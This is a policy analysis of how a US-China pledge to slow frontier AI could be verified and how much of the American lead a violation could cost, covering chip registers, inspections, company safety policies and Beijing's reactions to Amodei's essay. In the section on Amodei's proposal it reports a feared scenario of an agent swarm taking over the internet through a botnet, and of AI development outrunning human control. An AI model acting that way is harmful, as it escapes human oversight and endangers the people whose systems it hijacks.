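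The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which predates his questions, answers some of them. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the halt and could change its limits. This settles who decides, but a two-member council can easily deadlock. The condition for resuming development, that it be safe, is also vague, and the two governments might interpret the same tests very differently. The tests chosen by DeepSeek and those chosen by CAISI already give results that differ by six months for the same model.

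Each government would also have its own interest in the verdict. Under the ceiling of 100, every extra month would help China catch up, so its representatives would have a reason to say that AI was still too dangerous, while American representatives would have a reason to say the opposite. Under a freeze, China might also want to continue if it expected the compute gap to widen afterwards. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a member voted to continue out of fear of AI or because the restriction helped their country.

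An end date avoids the deadlock. If restraint lasts sixty days and continues only when both governments agree to extend it, neither can force the other to continue. The drawback is that either government can also end it by doing nothing, however dangerous AI has become. This may be acceptable for a small first step, but it defeats the purpose of a halt meant to last until researchers have solved the safety problem.

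Scher and colleagues answer the question about other countries mainly with chip controls. Investors and researchers could move abroad, but they would struggle to train frontier models there if the coalition tracked AI chips and restricted exports of the equipment to make them. The agreement would also limit research, use interviews with researchers to check compliance, and allow sanctions and visa bans. These measures support part of Ball's point about autocratic methods. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course creates more. They agree with him that the halt would have to be global.

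Continuations would invite other countries to join its agreement but might let them build more data centres to serve their own people. That could make the limits more attractive to them, but American investors might then fund the laboratories Ball worries about.

These problems are much smaller for a short pledge. A chip factory takes years to build, so nobody would start one abroad to escape a sixty-day delay. A ten-year halt would give investors time and a reason to build one.

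## Checking whether China has matched the pledge

If Beijing answered the sixty-day delay with one of its own, American officials would need to find out whether Chinese companies were observing it, because an insincere government would readily announce a delay that nobody could check.

Finding no violations is stronger evidence of sincerity when the search was more thorough. In the earlier example of a demanding offer, 25 out of 100 governments matched it, and 20 of those were sincere. Suppose that the other five all cheat, and that American officials look for violations in China and find none. The estimated chance that China is sincere then rises from 80% to 94% if their checks would have caught three in four cheats, but only to 82% if they would have caught one in ten.

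### Watching from outside

Public releases are the easiest to check. If Chinese companies promised not to release a new frontier model for sixty days and one of them released one anyway, people would notice within hours. If the model were open-weight, testers could download it the same day and work out fairly soon whether it was capable enough to break the pledge. They would have to use their own tests, because a developer's choice of tests can change the estimate of how far a model trails the frontier by months, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders would not see a model that a company finished but used only internally.

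Model releases also provide evidence about training, but only after it has happened. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI chips with built-in devices that confirm how their owners use them. If inspectors could match every public model to a confirmed training run, they could infer that a large undeclared run was unlikely. The paper acknowledges that a country could still train models in private. The inference is reasonable for companies that need customers, but much weaker for a government programme that may never release anything.

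Large data centres are easy to detect. Scher and colleagues write that a site with more than 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, usually has a large footprint, an electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts. The number has surely grown, but analysts could still monitor them all.

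Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, roughly how big it is and whether it is running, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They are therefore a poor check on training runs, but they are suited to checking a limit on new data-centre capacity, since analysts can often spot a site while it is still under construction.

Satellites are more useful if the limit on training is high. If chips run as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would need about 77 days for a run with the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. Satellites can usually find a cluster of that size. But 1,000 H100s could complete a run about a tenth as large, like Kimi K2.5's, in the same time, and Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for clusters that small. Washington would therefore find it easier to check that China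 had stayed below the largest American run than below China's own largest run.

Power data will also become less useful as chips improve. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the rate that *Mechanisms to Verify* cites, doing the work of those 100,000 H100s will take only about 32 megawatts in three years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that a well-hidden site would be hard to detect through outside surveillance, and that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters.

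### Counting the chips

A freeze or ceiling on total compute requires counting chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Each government would also give an international technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

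The draft's timetable is slower for small clusters. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years. Most chips are in the biggest clusters, so the early stages would cover most of the compute.

Counting chips is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. AI Frontiers concludes that inspectors could compare the manufacturers' sales records with the chips each country declares, then check further with satellite images and electricity data.

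That may work better for chips made from now on than for those already in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country, and ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute has a range of three million. An error of 100,000 H100s would matter a great deal, because that many could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in about eight days.

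Even an accurate count would not show how the chips were being used. To check their use, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to running finished models. Remote monitoring through the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think a secure version is two to five years away.

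### People who know

A secret AI project would need researchers, construction workers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify* judges that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could all be in use within a year. These sources can provide evidence about any kind of pledge, including promises about research, which satellites cannot check.

Nobody can predict when someone will come forward. With the Soviet biological weapons programme, it took about fourteen years. A source may also be mistaken or have a grudge, so officials would want to confirm a report before acting on it.

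The draft agreement tries to encourage whistleblowers by forbidding retaliation against them and their families and offering them asylum. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because governments would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread. That is plausible for a treaty to prevent extinction, but less so for a sixty-day delay, which a Chinese engineer might not think is worth risking prison for.

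### Declarations and spot checks

Each government could declare its large data centres and training runs and let the other check some of them. Implausible declarations would attract attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

Random visits alone would probably be too slow to reach a site that was breaking the rules before a sixty-day pledge ended. Suppose China declares fifty data centres, one of them is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten at random each quarter. They have a 20% chance of reaching that one in the first quarter and about a 59% chance within a year.

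Inspectors with a specific suspicion could move faster. Under the draft agreement, a government that received a complaint would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The executive council could then order a challenge inspection, and inspectors would get access to the site within 24 hours. Each country would accept up to twenty challenge inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so Beijing, as a member, could veto one at a Chinese site. Washington would learn something from a veto, but it still wouldn't know what was happening at the site.

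In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Seismologists at the time could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. That summer's treaty did not ban underground tests, and Scher and colleagues say this was because such tests were difficult to detect. Drafters of an AI pledge could likewise limit only what both sides can check.

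Chinese regulators already have some of the powers needed to check compliance. They can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. However, no outside evaluator has a continuing role in a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model. If Beijing inspected its own companies and sent Washington the results, American officials would still have to trust Beijing's report.

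### Inspectors inside the laboratories

In their AI Frontiers proposal for mutual audits, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety call their scheme whole-lab inspection. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja think this would be simple to set up because most AI companies already record so much, including employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search the records.

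With that access, inspectors could probably notice a large unapproved training run within days by starting with the jobs that used the most compute. They could also check limits that nobody can observe from outside, such as limits on how long AI agents may do research without supervision and limits on post-training, the further training a model gets after its first and largest run. To check post-training, inspectors would test the model before and after to see how much its capabilities had improved.

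Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that verification depends entirely on physical access, and that inspectors would also need to know that no large project existed elsewhere. A commenter on the article on the forum LessWrong objected that security agencies would keep inspectors out of classified sites to avoid giving up an advantage in such an important technology. One reply was that chip factories are too hard to hide for a country to build up much secret compute, and that other countries could sabotage any site that refused inspection. That answer relies on the chip count, which is least certain for the chips China already has.

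Scher and colleagues go further and propose ways to check compliance with a ban on research into better algorithms. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, track where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is a manageable number to monitor. Inspectors would also compare the code for permitted training runs with a list of approved techniques, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done banned research.

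They admit this would probably catch large projects but could miss a few researchers working with ordinary computers. They also say it is much easier to confirm that nobody is training a new model than to confirm that existing models are not doing dangerous research. In 2025 they thought checking existing models could wait, because the models of the time did not seem capable enough. That check looks more urgent now that more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for tools to pace "automated AI development".

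*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, rejects the idea of verification. It argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that a research programme that obeys an AI treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. This is too pessimistic about large training runs. Compute is a reasonable equivalent of tonnage, although a fixed limit would need regular revision as algorithms improved. The argument is more convincing for research, where the same experiment might make a model cheaper, safer or more capable, and the researchers may not know which until they see the results.

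### How long a violation could last

The detection times below are rough judgements, and they assume that China has agreed to any check that needs its permission.

| Pledge | Main checks | Likely detection time | What the checks could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new public releases | Downloads and independent tests | Days | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Limit on new data-centre capacity | Satellite images | Weeks or months, often before the site opens | Small sites |
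| Limit on large training runs | Chip records and inspectors | Days or weeks at a declared site; months or longer elsewhere | Runs at undeclared sites |
| Pause at a dangerous capability | Evaluators inside the laboratory | Weeks | Abilities that the tests do not bring out |
| Reports of serious incidents | Whistleblowers and victims | Unpredictable | Incidents that harmed nobody outside the company |
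| Limit on algorithmic research | Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers | Months or years | Small teams |

Without inspectors, a sixty-day limit on training could easily expire before anyone in Washington discovered a violation. The United States also loses more the longer cheating goes undetected. A sixty-day delay in releases is much easier to check, but it restrains AI development less because companies can keep training.

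### Why an honest government might refuse

Inspectors who can tell whether a laboratory is keeping a promise can also learn a great deal about how it builds its models. Choussat and Khoja compare their scheme with the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. But an inspector can count warheads without learning how to make one, whereas someone who reads an AI company's code and experiment logs may learn how to copy its best model. Choussat and Khoja argue that rivals can already steal most of these secrets, but a government might still not want to hand them over.

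The United States has more commercial secrets to lose because its companies are ahead. China might worry more about exposing military work, or about a chip register that showed how it had obtained chips despite American export controls. It could refuse inspectors for those reasons and still intend to observe a limit on training. American officials might well refuse to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI for similar reasons.

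Less intrusive checks would make a refusal easier to interpret. The draft agreement would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Engineers are also developing ways to confirm a single claim, for example that a data centre is running only finished models, without revealing the models or the data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that does this by repeating parts of the computation on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in promoting it, and a single rack is far smaller than a national network of data centres. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team that tries to defeat similar systems and publishes the results, including the failures.

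Washington could offer Beijing a choice between full inspection, automated monitoring and a neutral inspector. If Beijing rejected inspectors but proposed another check that would probably catch a violation, it would more likely be protecting secrets than planning to cheat. If it rejected every check, including those that would reveal almost nothing, American officials would have more reason to suspect that it meant to cheat.

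## Limiting the loss if China does not match

Even with good checks, American officials might not discover a Chinese violation until months after it began. Before making an offer, they can estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose in that time and design the pledge to keep the loss tolerable.

### Three ways to lose

If China openly refused a conditional pledge, the American lead would be unchanged, because American companies would not have slowed down. The administration would have spent some political effort, and Beijing would have learned which limits Washington was ready to accept and could treat them as the starting point for its next demand.

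An unanswered first step sets the United States back more, because American companies slow down while Washington waits. But if Beijing has announced nothing by the deadline, American officials know that China has not matched the step and can end the slowdown.

A false match is the most dangerous outcome because American officials think the pledge is working while Chinese companies carry on in secret. The officials may even extend the pledge, and the loss grows until someone finds out.

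A simple formula gives the loss from an unanswered first step or a false match:

*lead lost* = (1 − *s*) × (*d* + *r*)

Here *s* is the fraction of their normal pace that American companies keep, *d* is the number of months until Washington knows the pledge has failed, and *r* is the number of months the companies then need to return to full pace. The formula assumes China advances at the normal US pace. In *d* + *r* months, China therefore makes *d* + *r* months of progress, while the United States makes *s*(*d* + *r*) months of progress.

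A six-month American lead is within the range of recent estimates. If American companies work at half pace, Washington discovers after two months that China has not matched the slowdown, and the companies take another month to return to full pace, the United States would lose 1.5 months of that lead and still be 4.5 months ahead. The loss would be a quarter of the lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the same share when he told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a country two years ahead might spend six months on safety.

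If the companies stop completely, and it takes six months to discover that China has not matched them and two more to recover, the United States loses eight months. Its six-month lead becomes a two-month deficit. A secret Chinese training run at an undeclared site could easily stay hidden for six months.

The hardest number to estimate is *s*, because a company that says it has stopped usually continues some work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some but not all of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If those projects kept up 30% of the normal pace, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back by about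 one month of progress instead of 1.4.

OpenAI has suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"). Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published.

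Chinese companies might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to copy. If they advanced at 80% of the normal US pace, they would gain only 0.9 months in the half-pace case.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The formula fails if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, because a month then no longer represents a fixed amount of progress. This may already be happening. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

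If AI doubled the American pace but not the Chinese one, American companies that stopped for a month would give up progress that China would need two months to match. The formula would show only half of that loss.

An American deficit could also grow after American companies restarted. In the full-stop case, China ends up two months ahead. If its new models let Chinese researchers work twice as fast, they would make what used to be four months of progress in the two months American companies needed to reach the level China had at the restart. The gap in capability would have doubled, even with both countries working as hard as they could.

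Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate, and thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so it should advance faster as AI takes over research. On this view, the United States could catch up after briefly falling behind, and the formula exaggerates the lasting damage.

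Parrack considers the serious objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If five American companies split the American total equally, each would have less than twice as much compute as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. He also considers the possibility that export controls fail and the possibility that the United States loses its lead by accident. Such an accident is more likely when officials use a formula that assumes steady progress.

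### What a restart cannot recover

The recovery time, *r*, covers reloading the chips and restarting delayed work, but not replacing researchers who left during the pause or investors who put their money elsewhere. A developer that gave up an electricity contract might wait years for another.

Anthropic avoided much of this by reassigning staff. According to UA.News, it had already transferred dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These staff could presumably return to their old jobs. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though shares can rise for other reasons. Investors might also react very differently to a national halt with no end date.

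If Washington shared incident reports or let Chinese specialists watch a training run, China would keep what it learned even if the pledge collapsed. Washington should therefore decide what to share on the assumption that the pledge will fail.

A pause can also protect a lead in a way that is not included in the formula. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If such work stops a rival from stealing a model, it could save more of the lead than would be lost to the delay.

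### Devices that limit the loss

The table starts from the full-stop case and changes the terms of the pledge. It divides the two months of recovery into one month for officials to decide what to do and one for companies to restart.

| Terms of the pledge | Calculation | Months lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop with no limiting device | 1 × (6 + 2) | 8 | −2 |
| Preserved capacity halves the restart time | 1 × (6 + 1.5) | 7.5 | −1.5 |
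| Automatic resumption removes the month of deliberation | 1 × (6 + 1) | 7 | −1 |
| Smaller scope keeps half the normal pace | 0.5 × (6 + 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Expiry after two months | 1 × (2 + 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Smaller scope, expiry and preserved capacity | 0.5 × (2 + 0.5) | 1.25 | 4.75 |

When detection is slow, a fast restart hardly helps, because most of the loss has already happened. A smaller scope and an early expiry date limit the loss much more, but they also weaken the pledge the most, since they reduce American restraint even if China complies fully. Automatic resumption and preserved capacity leave that restraint in place for as long as China complies.

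The pledge could take effect on a later date, or only after inspectors had confirmed that China had begun to comply. This delay protects the United States against a refusal or an early violation, but not against cheating that starts later. It also gives companies in both countries time to start the biggest training runs they can before the limit applies. Drafters could prevent that by applying the limit to runs already under way. Beijing might not mind a delay if both countries started on the same day, but if each insisted on seeing the other start first, the pledge would never take effect.

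A pledge could limit the loss by covering only the largest pretraining runs, as Anthropic's delay covered only its next model. But companies might then move staff and chips to work outside the limit, such as post-training, and progress would barely slow. Beijing could reasonably ask what the United States had given up, and even an insincere Chinese government would readily match the limit.

A narrow limit could be more useful if it applied to using AI to speed up AI development. Amodei has proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, as Asianet Newsable reported. Companies could keep selling their models during the wait. However, only someone inside the company could check that its researchers were not using the new model.

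A limit that expires after sixty days caps the loss even if nobody detects a violation. Washington can also let it lapse without accusing China of anything, which matters when the evidence is weak. But companies might prepare larger training runs for day 61, in which case the pledge would change their schedules more than their progress. If Beijing did not want to respond, it could wait for the limit to expire. It might also mistake a very short limit for an ordinary product delay, so Washington would need to say in advance what Chinese action would lead it to renew the limit.

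Officials could meet every three months to decide whether to continue the pledge. If they acted only at those meetings, they would respond to evidence of a violation six weeks late on average, and during a full stop the United States would lose about 1.5 months of its lead in that time. They would therefore need a way to call an emergency review. The officials who negotiated the pledge might be slow to admit that it had failed, which is a reason to have someone else review it. Beijing would have more confidence in the reviews if the criteria were published, because otherwise Washington could easily use any review to abandon the pledge.

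American companies could automatically return to full pace as soon as a named agency confirmed a violation. This would avoid a long argument in Washington and give a cheat less time to exploit American restraint. The main problem is false alarms. In the earlier example, 25 governments matched a demanding offer and five cheated. If the checks caught three in four cheats but also wrongly accused one in ten honest governments, about 35% of the accusations would be false. Each false accusation would end a pledge that China was keeping. A short suspension, during which Beijing could explain the evidence, would reduce that risk but add a few weeks' delay. It would also make the offer more acceptable to a sincere Chinese government, which would otherwise fear that a hostile American official could use a false report to end the deal.

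American companies could keep their chips installed, their teams together and their code ready, so that they could resume quickly if China did not match the pledge. Idle chips are expensive, and managers would be tempted to use them for the research that the pledge was supposed to slow. Companies could instead use the chips to serve customers or do safety research, provided that inspectors could distinguish this work from the restricted research. Chinese officials would probably dislike this arrangement, because a country that can resume within days has less to lose by breaking its word. They might still accept it if China could preserve its own capacity. A United States that could restart quickly would also have less reason to panic over an ambiguous report about China's compliance.

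### Competitor clauses in company policies

AI companies have already had to limit their promises of restraint to ones they could keep if their rivals carried on. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

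The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes pausing depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it promises to delay until its own measures are at least as good. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

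Both promises to delay apply only at a very high level of capability. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the corresponding threshold at a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or at a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.

Anthropic's commitments also leave out the hardest case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to delay, because if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. American officials have the same worry about a Chinese company that ignores a pledge.

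Washington could copy the lead condition and promise restraint only while the United States was at least, say, three months ahead. This limit would be useful if officials could measure the lead, but estimates for a single Chinese model have differed by six months depending on who chose the tests, and a government that was cheating would hide its best model to appear further behind than it was. The limit would also have to allow for the time companies need to restart. If restarting from a full stop took two months, officials would have to act when the lead fell to five months to keep a lead of three.

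Beijing would object that under such a condition, the United States would slow down while it was winning and speed up as soon as China got close. Anthropic's condition is also weak because it depends on what Anthropic believes about its own lead. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a trigger that only Washington could judge.

OpenAI chose a different trigger in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of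 the clause. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the clause may have changed.

A public release is much easier to confirm than a change in the lead. Officials drafting a pledge could also borrow OpenAI's other conditions by publishing their evidence before relaxing a limit and keeping some safeguards whatever China did. But a trigger based on public releases would miss a model that a Chinese company trained in secret and never released. It could also let one reckless company weaken everyone else's safeguards.

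Both companies later held back without waiting for their rivals. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic's six-week delay did not depend on what its competitors did either, and the company said it would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its safety progress in January. So an escape clause in a company's policy does not show that the company will refuse to act alone, and Beijing could wrongly infer such a refusal from a cautious American pledge.

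These examples are a limited guide for governments. Anthropic's delay lets OpenAI gain ground on it, but reduces the American lead only slightly if OpenAI or another American company is close behind and keeps going. A national pledge would slow all of them at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also relies on pressures that have no real equivalent between Washington and Beijing. He encourages new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and thinks those companies then become more interested in adopting it.

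Company clauses could also interfere with a national pledge. If OpenAI still had its 2025 provision, a risky release by another American company could lead OpenAI to relax its safeguards while the pledge was in force. Chinese officials might see that as an American breach, even though the US government had not made the decision.

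## How chip export controls change the way Beijing reads an offer

A longer lead over China makes it safer for the United States to show restraint that China might not match. Washington has tried to protect that lead mainly by keeping advanced AI chips out of China. This makes it hard for Beijing to trust an American proposal that both sides slow down, because the United States has been trying to slow China's progress since 2022 without limiting its own.

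### From the 2022 rules to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would usually refuse, for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the department tightened the rules to cover those too. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

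In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. By then it had also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, but it allowed sales again in the summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25% going to the US government.

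Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that under rules from January 2026, H200 chips sold to China had to pass through the United States for testing first, which made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. By the May summit Washington had reportedly approved around ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so full orders would have increased China's total compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by more than a quarter.

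Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers replied that he was leaving out the American conditions. They said Beijing was reluctant to accept the revenue share and the testing because doing so would recognise Washington's authority over the supply chain. They also said it did not want to build critical infrastructure on a supply that Washington could cut off. Both explanations are probably partly right. News reports in January said Beijing had approved more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so it was not simply refusing American chips. But few orders had followed by November, according to Bessent.

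Looser controls may be worth less to Beijing than American officials assume, especially if Washington can reverse them. China's hesitation also shows that it can turn down something useful because of the terms attached.

### The slowdown Amodei proposed

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed both slowing down AI and restricting China (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared, after the Hugging Face break-in, that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

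He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
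- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. He concluded that democracies should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian quotes both passages in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

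He also wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But a year's delay could leave the United States behind China, since most recent estimates put the American lead at six to eight months. He therefore needed either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead.

To protect the lead, Amodei's essay urged Washington to ban sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, pursue smugglers, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also wanted better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of someone else's.

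Amodei was much less definite about what he wanted from China. He wrote that global pacing would require its cooperation, but in outlining the third step he proposed no specific limit for China to accept and no American concession in return. In the November sequel, he described that step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

### Replies from Beijing

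Two days after the essay appeared, a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about it. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The ministry also said all parties should work together on AI, but it did not directly address whether China should slow down.

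Accounts differ on what the Commerce Ministry was responding to. Stan writes that it called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony in AI. But *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes a response to a different document, in which the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models the week before the essay. The ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. It may have made both statements. If it made only the one AP describes, it was defending Chinese companies and said nothing about a slowdown.

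The state-run Global Times was harsher. Its 13 September editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping himself. This is a serious mistake for anyone trying to infer Chinese intentions, because such an editorial shows what line the authorities are comfortable with, but Xi could still accept something quite different in a negotiation.

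The newspaper also published a report, which People's Daily Online carried as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). In it, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei was openly trying to slow China down while admitting he would eventually need its cooperation. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide national security.

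Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Her criticism is stronger evidence of a real obstacle than Xiang's, because she was also arguing that month for the two countries to advance AI safety together. If a scholar who favours cooperation suspects a commercial motive, officials less keen on cooperating probably do too.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, and accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. Chen seems to take the dangers of AI seriously, but the dangerous AI he describes is in foreign hands. Someone with that view could want more safety measures and still see a slower Chinese programme as a threat.

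### Why the essay was a poor test

Amodei could make commitments for Anthropic, such as accepting embedded evaluators, but not for the United States, and no American official was offering to negotiate a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later he called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. If Guo had welcomed a slowdown, he would have been siding with an American executive against the president, ten days before Xi was due to meet Trump.

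The journalist Alex Shultz mocked Amodei's diplomatic ambitions in a post titled *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Shultz noted that Amodei had just told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

Chinese officials already had plenty of evidence for this. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. A month later, Amodei compared selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University had already interpreted Anthropic's conditional pause proposal of June 2026 as part of the company's long-term positioning. None of this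 means Amodei was insincere about safety, but a Chinese official could easily explain the essay without assuming he was sincere.

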